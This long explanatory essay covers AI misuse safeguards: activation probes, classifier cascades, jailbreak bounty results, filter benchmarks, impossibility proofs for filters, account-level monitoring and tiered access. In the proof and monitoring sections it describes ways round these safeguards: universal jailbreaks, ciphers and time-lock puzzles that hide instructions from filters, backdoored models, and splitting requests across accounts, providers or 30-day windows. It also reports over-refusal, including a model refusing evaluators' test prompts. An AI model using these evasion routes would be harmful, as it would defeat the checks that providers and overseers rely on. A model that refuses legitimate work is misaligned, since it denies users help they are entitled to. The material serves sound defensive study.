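Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are the learned values, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe needs very little extra computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only someone running the model can use a probe, because the activations never leave the server.

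Each training label applies to a whole conversation, which complicates training a probe. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so a low score on a harmless opening carries little or no penalty. They also average scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

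Providers often combine these methods in a cascade, in which a filter that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more examines only what the first flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. The first filter can be quite oversensitive, because its flags lead to a closer check, not a refusal.

### Why a fixed threshold is not a fixed rule

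The instruction "stop the answer if the score is above 0.9" is as definite as a list of permitted email addresses, and on the same assumptions, including that the code is correct, a company can guarantee that software will follow it. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a coding error initially let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Engineers can completely fix a bug in the code, but they can't do the same when a classifier gives a harmful answer a score of only 0.3, because the code has worked as intended. The score depends on the examples used to train the classifier, so the control still relies on judgement.

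Developers also choose different scales for their scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which compares filters on South-East Asian languages, had to convert whole numbers from 0 to 7 (Microsoft's Azure), whole numbers from 0 to 3 (Google) and any value from 0 to 1 (OpenAI) to a common scale. The proportion of texts scoring 0.9 that are harmful depends heavily on how common harmful texts are in the traffic, and need not be nine in ten.

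### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 malicious requests and misses 5, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Of roughly 10,095 flags, only 95 are correct, or 0.94%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other two rows show a stricter and a more lenient threshold. All the error rates are invented.

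| Threshold | Malicious requests caught | Missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle (95%, 0.1%) | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Lenient (80%, 0.01%) | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |

To catch 95 malicious requests and have half of its flags be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests. This is difficult because misuse is so rare. If 1 million of the 10 million requests were malicious, more than 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

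Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does with them. If it passes flagged requests to a weaker model, one harmless request in a thousand gets a somewhat worse answer. If employees spend five minutes on each flag, they need about 840 hours to find 95 malicious requests. Reporting every flagged user to the police would be indefensible, since over 99% of the reports would concern harmless requests.

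### Repeated attempts

A person whose request is refused can try again. If the classifier has a 5% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 51% for 14 attempts and about 90% for 45.

Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same text again will usually produce the same score, so repetition alone rarely helps. A classifier with a 5% miss rate could even miss the same 5% of requests every time and catch all the others, so some people would succeed immediately and others never would. But people also learn from refusals, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Difficulty also varies by subject. In the contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, four reports answered the hardest question in enough detail, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

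When a harmful project needs many answers, an attacker's chance of getting them all depends on whether the steps are independent. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if one way of prompting works for every question, the chance is much closer to 60%. Sharma and colleagues therefore focus on preventing universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get around the safeguards on most questions in a subject.

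Bans lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's guide from the time of GPT-4, describes providers that respond to repeated flags with a warning, reduced access or a ban. In the example with independent attempts, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting anything through if the ban comes after the first flag, and 14% if it comes after the third. But an attacker who can open 15 accounts can be flagged 45 times before losing them all, which brings the chance back to 90%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account.

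Bans also remove honest users. Suppose 100,000 people send the 10 million requests, 100 each. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a ban after one flag would remove about 9,500 honest people, and a ban after three flags would remove about 15. The second figure is too low, because false alarms tend to fall on the same people, such as a chemistry teacher who sends borderline requests every week.

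A provider can also make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only for refusals by the kinds of classifier with the lowest false positive rates, presumably because honest users would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's first large test was a contest to break a prototype. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary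 traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a system for questions about chemical weapons that needed less computing, and tested it automatically on 5,681 attacks of kinds absent from its training data. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and they added 23.7% to the computing required. People spent the 3,000 hours testing the earlier system, whereas the small increase in refusals was measured on this later one. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty programme on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

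Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor that scores each answer together with the question that prompted it, because some answers look harmless on their own. A probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. They developed this design in stages and had people attack each version. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

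| System | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

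The clearest result is the reduction in additional computing, from 23.7% for the original system to roughly 1%, according to Anthropic. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rebuilt first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from there is about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

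The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the version with a small classifier and a larger one either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

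These figures don't measure how often the classifiers miss real misuse. The number of vulnerabilities per attempt depends on who is trying and how, and most attempts in a contest are experiments. In real traffic, Anthropic can count refusals but not the harmful requests that passed, because it would have to recognise them first. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the service in the worked example would refuse 5,000 of its 10 million requests, and its operator couldn't tell from that number alone whether it had stopped 95 of the malicious ones or none.

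### Independent comparisons

Anthropic does not offer these classifiers as a separate product, so outsiders can't easily compare them with others. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, from 17 developers, that a company could add to its own service. Some were specialised filters, and others were general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to judge the text. The test of requests contained 1,100 harmful examples in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones.

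The best specialised filters and the best general models both detected 93–96% of harmful content, with similarly low rates of false alarms, but the filters were typically about five times faster. General models were better at detecting jailbreaks on three of four test sets, but they were slower, and the closed commercial ones cost roughly 10 to 100 times as much. The top two systems for detecting prompt injection were both specialised detectors.

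These results partly revise those of an earlier version of the benchmark. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general models consistently did better than specialised commercial products, and judged none of the five products it tested fit for high-stakes use.

A test with 300 harmless requests can't establish a very low rate of false alarms. Even a filter that passed all 300 could still wrongly flag about 1% of harmless requests, which would mean 100,000 false alarms in the worked example. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline requests, which makes the labels reliable but removes the cases that are hardest to judge.

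Classifiers can be much less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available classifiers. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 82.0% of harmful prompts and passed 91.2% of harmless ones. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 new prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data, though the new prompts may also have been harder. The gap was only 6.5 points for another classifier, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper is a single-author preprint and its breakdown of the test set adds up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445.

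A filter that blocked everything would catch every attack, so a high detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. *Omni-UBench* (2026) makes this point about filters for text, images and sound. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected more attacks than two rival methods, but it also rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), compared with one and three for the others.

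An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every prompt.

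### What the text does not contain

Better training can reduce many of these errors, but it can't supply information that is missing from the text. Suppose that 1,000 people send the same request for a realistic phishing email, 990 to train their staff and 10 to commit fraud. A classifier that works only from the text must give all 1,000 requests the same score. The provider can then refuse 990 honest people or help 10 fraudsters, and no threshold separates them. (There are also formal results on the limits of filters, which concern harder cases than this one.)

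Asking people for their purpose helps only if the provider can check the answer. A fraudster can write "this is for staff training" as easily as a trainer can. That sentence may change the classifier's score, but the classifier has no access to the company, its staff or the training course. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals", which are facts about the user rather than the text.

Providers can avoid having to judge a user's purpose by writing a policy about subject matter. Anthropic's biology policy for Fable 5 treats dual-use requests in fields such as virology as grounds for switching to a weaker model, whoever sends them. The classifier then only has to detect whether a request concerns virology research, which is easier than judging its purpose. Honest virologists can be switched to the weaker model too, but Anthropic offers verified organisations a separate route to fuller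 access.

A classifier also scores an answer before anyone has used it, so the email about concert tickets gets the same score whether it stays in a draft novel or goes to 10,000 people. And a high score does not mean that harmful instructions would work. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous claims in their test answers were true, because the filters are meant to recognise harmful intent and types of content, not to verify facts. Flagging an answer full of mistakes can therefore count as a correct detection, even though anyone who followed it might have failed.

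## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Better training can make a content classifier miss fewer harmful texts. But several groups of computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch every harmful text and still let every harmless one through. The assumptions matter because a proof about every possible text or some possible model may have little bearing on a particular service.

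*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that receives a text and a set P of permitted texts. The filter returns the text unchanged if it is in P, and otherwise returns a permitted substitute, such as "I am unable to answer". The provider can define P syntactically, by the characters a text contains ("no word from this list"), or semantically, by what the text means ("no instructions for tax fraud"). Code can check a word list exactly. The paper's main theorems are about semantic definitions.

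### Programs that nobody can classify in advance

A provider may want to block model-written programs that do something harmful, such as deleting a stranger's files. Glukhov and colleagues connect this task with Rice's 1953 theorem, which applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the actions that programs perform.

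A perfect detector of file-deleting programs is impossible. Suppose one existed. For any program M, someone could write a new program that runs a sealed-off copy of M and deletes files once M finishes. The new program would delete files if and only if M finishes, so the detector would also reveal whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

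*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which the forbidden action is "opening the safe". A program goes through the even numbers greater than 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture implies that it never will, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Anyone who could certify this program as safe would therefore have settled an open problem. Running it for a million steps does not settle the question, because it might open the safe later. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but it cannot certify every safe program.

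Amer and colleagues extend this to filters in general. If a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden texts and passes all permitted ones exists exactly when some procedure can decide which texts are forbidden. Without such a procedure, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a finite list of banned programs must miss some programs with the banned behaviour, since infinitely many programs share any given behaviour.

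But Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models return texts of limited length. With a limit on length, there are only finitely many texts, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists in principle. For answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to use.

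A time limit has a similar effect. A filter can find out whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on at least some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases turned out to be the work of adversaries and not typical of programs in general. This is more reassuring for a company checking its own employees' code than for one checking code that attackers have requested.

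Control is much easier when it acts on the program's actions instead of its text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor which observes every action, and can stop each one, prevents every deletion without stopping any program that deletes nothing. The absence of deletions is a safety property in the sense of Schneider's theorem, and the monitor does not have to predict what the program will do. But it does not help when the forbidden event is the delivery of a text to a reader, because the monitor would then have to judge the text before delivering it, which is the filter's original task.

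Amer and colleagues also prove that no procedure can identify every message that would lead its recipient to a harmful act. In their proof, the recipient is an ideal machine that carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Texts in a private code

Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem that does apply to texts of limited length. It starts from the reasonable requirement that a provider that forbids a text because of what it conveys should also forbid any encrypted copy that the recipient can decrypt.

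Suppose a provider permits text A, "The roses need water", and forbids text B, which explains how to commit a tax fraud. A user asks the model to answer in a private code in which each text stands for the other. To convey B, the model sends A. The filter receives A and cannot determine whether it is literal or coded. To guarantee that B is never conveyed, the filter has to block A.

The same argument works for every other permitted text, because some code pairs each of them with a forbidden one. So if the provider forbids any text, it must forbid them all. In the paper's notation, P is either ∅, the empty set, or Σⁿ, the set of all texts up to length n.

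The weak point is the step from "the user may have such a code" to "the filter must act as if the user has it". Almost nobody who receives a sentence about roses has a code that turns it into an explanation of tax fraud, so a filter that passes the sentence will almost always be right. The exchange in the example also requires the user to choose A and B in advance, and a person who can write out B in full doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers often don't know which outputs the filter permits, and would have to use a general-purpose cipher. A cipher usually turns prose into gibberish, which a filter can refuse, although it will then also refuse some harmless encoded data that programmers ask for.

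The model also has to get the code from somewhere, normally the prompt, so a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together might detect it. Glukhov and colleagues say that the theorem does not cover such filters, or methods that use the model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer classifiers do both, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Rice's theorem may still limit them, because a user can describe the code as a program, and in general the only way to find out what a program will produce is to run it.

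The theorem is consistent with the existence of a table of correct verdicts for any limit on length, because the two results define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues use a fixed set of texts, which either includes the sentence about roses or doesn't. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether the sentence is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode, and no table of texts contains that information.

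### Hiding an instruction from a faster filter

Filtering prompts does not fully solve the problem of codes, even though the harmful request has to pass through the prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that prompt filters can fail too. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles. These take a chosen amount of computing to solve, however many processors work on them at once, but their maker can solve them quickly.

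In the standard version, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring r, squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only n and r must do the squarings one after another. The maker knows p and q, and can use them to replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with a much smaller one that gives the same remainder.

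The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution as the key.
2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt in which the puzzle and the encrypted instruction determine the wording. If a sentence could equally well contain "big" or "large", for example, the choice can represent a 0 or a 1.
3. The model recovers these digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

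A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, the digits look like the random choices that any writer makes, so the filter cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The theorem holds for any source of harmless prompts whose wording varies enough, but only for models built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions they find.

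Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but answer that security researchers have regretted dismissing artificial-looking weaknesses before. In 2016 somebody stole over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a fair reason not to ignore the result, but it doesn't show how likely an ordinary model is to behave like the one in the proof.

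The assumption about speed is much more realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and the company could then ask why it doesn't use the filter in place of the model. The theorem also applies to a cascade, in which a fast filter sends the prompts it flags to a slower one, because the fast filter would not flag a prompt whose instruction is hidden from it.

Two further theorems drop the assumption that the filter is faster. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter can detect the attacker's prompts in a feasible amount of time. But both theorems apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, as a model with a deliberately planted backdoor might. Letting the filter rewrite suspicious prompts, instead of just refusing them, does not solve the problem in general.

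#### Harm that appears only later

Ball and colleagues prove that every model has a harmful counterpart that runs about as fast and whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's by examining them. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. "Harmful" here means whatever a "harmfulness oracle" classifies as harmful, where the oracle is an idealised stand-in for what happens when somebody acts on the answer. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the oracle.

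In the proof, the answer hides a puzzle that the oracle can solve but that would take any feasible filter far too long. A fraudster could not solve it either, so would gain nothing from the answer without a key. The theorem therefore has limited relevance to misuse, where the user must be able to use the text. It is more relevant when the model itself is the source of the harm. For example, Ball and colleagues imagine a complex plan for reducing a firm's costs that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

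#### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They are responding partly to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could check the actions of a more powerful agent. Bengio and his co-authors accept that the checker must be as intelligent as the agent, so Ball and colleagues ask why anybody would use the untrusted agent at all.

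Their theorems show that no weak outside filter can be sufficient for every possible model, but not that a model with built-in judgement would be safe. A filter with access to the model's internals can also fail in the worst case. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a model can have hidden triggers which no efficient probe of its activations can predict.

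Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, treat helpfulness and harmlessness as separate criteria and prove that designers can soundly divide a system into modules along these lines. They assume that a test of harmlessness exists, so their proof is compatible with the results of Ball and colleagues, who describe situations in which no feasible filter could carry out that test.

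### From worst cases to error rates

None of these theorems gives the error rate of a real filter. A simple construction by Amer and colleagues shows that undecidability alone does not force a filter to make frequent mistakes. Their filter uses a finite set of texts that accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model returns, and it assumes that somebody has judged each of them correctly. It passes the permitted texts in the set and blocks every other text. It therefore never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one answer in 1,000, even if no procedure can decide the policy in general. Such a filter could not realistically be built for open-ended conversation, because answers seldom repeat.

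A low average error is less reassuring when people search for the exceptions. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden text past the filter, and λ the least harm that such a text causes. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ.

Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, half of these attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, however accurate the filter is for everybody else. The theorems don't provide any of these three numbers, so a provider has to estimate them from tests, contests and experience.

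### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a filter that judged every text correctly might not prevent harm, because a person can request the parts of a forbidden text separately. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. They write the forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted part and S is the plan for combining them. The user requests each part in a separate conversation, so the filter receives only one part at a time and never receives the plan. They credit the idea to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not harm people. In one of his examples, several robots each perform a seemingly innocent act, and together these acts poison someone.

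Word lists and other syntactic filters are open to the same attack. Even a filter that permits only two answers can be bypassed, because the answers can stand for 0 and 1 and spell out any text over many requests. This assumes a very capable model and little filtering of the requests themselves.

How much the parts help an attacker depends on how much of the difficulty lies in S. Every text consists of letters, but a person who can put the right letters in the right order already knows the text, so a model that supplies letters provides no uplift. The attack is more worrying when the parts are hard to produce and the plan is easy to find, perhaps from the model itself. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

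A provider could refuse all the parts, but most have many honest uses. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating this as a computer security problem, where access controls and user monitoring are standard responses to weaknesses that nobody can eliminate. Someone who keeps a record of an account's requests may notice a combination that no single request reveals. Deciding what the combination means still requires judgement, but the record provides more evidence.

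### Monitoring a whole account

This kind of monitoring requires stored conversations, but many companies prefer "zero data retention", under which the provider analyses each request and then discards it. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models when it introduced Fable 5, and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, which checking each interaction separately will not detect. Banks and other regulated firms found the new policy hard to accept.

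Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026, is a compromise. The customer keeps the conversations for 30 days in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which examines the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their users' intentions. The usual checks on individual requests continue.

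Examining requests together can help reveal the use of a stolen credential. Each of the thief's requests may look like an employee's ordinary work, while the overall pattern differs from the employee's habits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

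When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the case lists the category of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot read the conversations behind it. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. To investigate a case, they presumably have to find the conversations in their own logs.

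#### What remains open

Someone who spreads the parts of a project over a long enough period may evade the monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period its systems analyse at once. If they have only the required 30 days of records, they cannot connect requests made more than 30 days apart. Exame reports that the system also does not automatically include some customer data, such as uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

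The arrangement works best when an employee, a thief or an agent is misusing an honest customer's account. If the people who run the customer's company are misusing the model, the detailed alert goes to them. Anthropic would learn that its software had flagged something, but it could not read the conversations to check whether the flag was correct.

Using several accounts makes detection harder still. The software can compare records from one company's accounts if they are kept in the same storage. But an employee who asks for one part at work and another from a personal account at home leaves records in two places, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether its systems could connect them. The new system is available to eligible organisations but not to personal accounts.

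A person can also divide a project among providers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Each company's software monitors only that company's traffic, so each might find only a few harmless-looking requests. If the person produces the remaining parts with an open-weight model at home, no provider has a record of them. Even if providers shared their records, they would still need a way to tell that the same person was using the different accounts.

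## Identity checks and tiered access: judging the user instead of the text

Knowing who is behind an account would also help with requests whose wording doesn't reveal the user's intent. Suppose 990 security trainers and 10 fraudsters ask for the same phishing email. A provider that has only the text must help all of them or none. If it instead helps only people whose employer it has confirmed, and 900 trainers and one fraudster pass this check, it refuses the other 90 trainers and nine fraudsters.

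Under tiered access, a provider gives users different model abilities or safeguards depending on what it has verified about them.

### How a tier works

OpenAI runs such a scheme, called Daybreak, for cybersecurity work. Once OpenAI approves an organisation's application, an administrator there switches on access for particular employees or software projects. OpenAI says the user or their software must also turn on the access for each request. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with its own approval process, requests from the customer's software must also carry a key from an approved project and come from a listed network address.

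These checks are code-enforced because they only compare an account, a project or an address with stored values. OpenAI can guarantee that an unapproved account will not reach GPT-6 Cyber, as long as the code is correct and every request passes through it. The guarantee does not cover who is using the account or what that person wants.

Most of the judgement now happens at admission. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A reviewer can spend more time on an applicant than a classifier can on a message, and can use evidence from outside the conversation. But a mistake at admission is more serious, because admitting a criminal may let through thousands of harmful answers, while a classifier that misses a harmful request lets through one.

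Some judgement of individual messages remains as well. A classifier still has to recognise which requests from unverified users belong to a restricted subject.

### Matching credentials to subjects

Many safeguards infer a user's situation from the prompt and the earlier conversation. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the user supplies both, so an attacker can make up whatever situation helps. A government certificate or a confirmed post at a research institute is much harder to fabricate.

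Wybitul proposes that providers refuse dual-use requests by default and give verified users access to particular subjects. Experts would divide each field into categories and decide what verification each category requires. As the model writes an answer, a classifier would assign the answer to a category, and code would check whether the user holds the matching credential. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might be open to everybody, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If the classifier were unsure, the system could allow the answer but log it and review it more closely.

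The design is partly a response to what Wybitul, citing Glukhov and colleagues, calls decomposition attacks, in which an attacker requests a harmful text in separate parts. A question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise is ordinary immunology, but it could also be one part of a plan to make a virus evade the immune system. An attacker who wanted that part would need a credential, and rewording the question would not help. This only works for parts that a provider can restrict without obstructing too much harmless work, and Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may consist entirely of knowledge that harmless work also needs.

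Identity checks cost under $2 per user with existing services. They leave a record for investigators and probably deter some people, but knowing a user's name doesn't reveal what that user intends to do.

If a provider offers verification only for requests it already refuses, honest users can only gain. The effect on safety is less certain, because any attacker who passes the check receives answers the provider used to refuse everyone. Wybitul replies that the requirements can be strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but does not test this.

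Restricting answers that are now freely available would inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That average is a little misleading, because most of those queries presumably come from people who study or work in biology, and the rule would affect them much more often than others.

The classifier is the least developed part of the framework. A provider could train a separate model for each tier, leaving the restricted knowledge out of the lower ones, but might then have to maintain dozens of models. It could instead use classifiers like Anthropic's, but attackers can sometimes evade them. Wybitul suggests concentrating the knowledge of each restricted subject in a small module inside the model. The system would check the user's credentials whenever the module became active, and an attacker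 who kept it inactive would lose access to the knowledge it holds. Nobody had built this when Wybitul proposed it, and Wybitul describes the whole framework as a high-level proposal.

### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

OpenAI announced that it was preparing a trusted access programme after its models had improved quickly at hacking exercises. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now operates as Daybreak and has two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research.

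| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
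| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. So an independent researcher with Blue approval normally gets the same refusals from GPT-6 Astra as any other customer. Some safeguards remain even in Red.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model is still trained to refuse such requests, so OpenAI had to train another model to reach 95.0%. The test was OpenAI's own and used requests that the ordinary model is meant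 to refuse, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with routine defensive work.

Red mainly changes which tasks a model will carry out, and the two models differ less in ability than one might infer from these figures. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits in one test. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a harder test on Chrome's JavaScript engine under the standard limit on turns. It was also better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

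OpenAI's guide to the scheme doesn't say how many applicants are accepted or how many members later abuse their access, so outsiders can't work out how well the admission decision separates defenders from attackers. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the extra checks on applicants as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, as the same model in two configurations that differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in high-risk, dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly.

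The previous pair, released in June 2026, worked the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic was also working on a more standardised programme.

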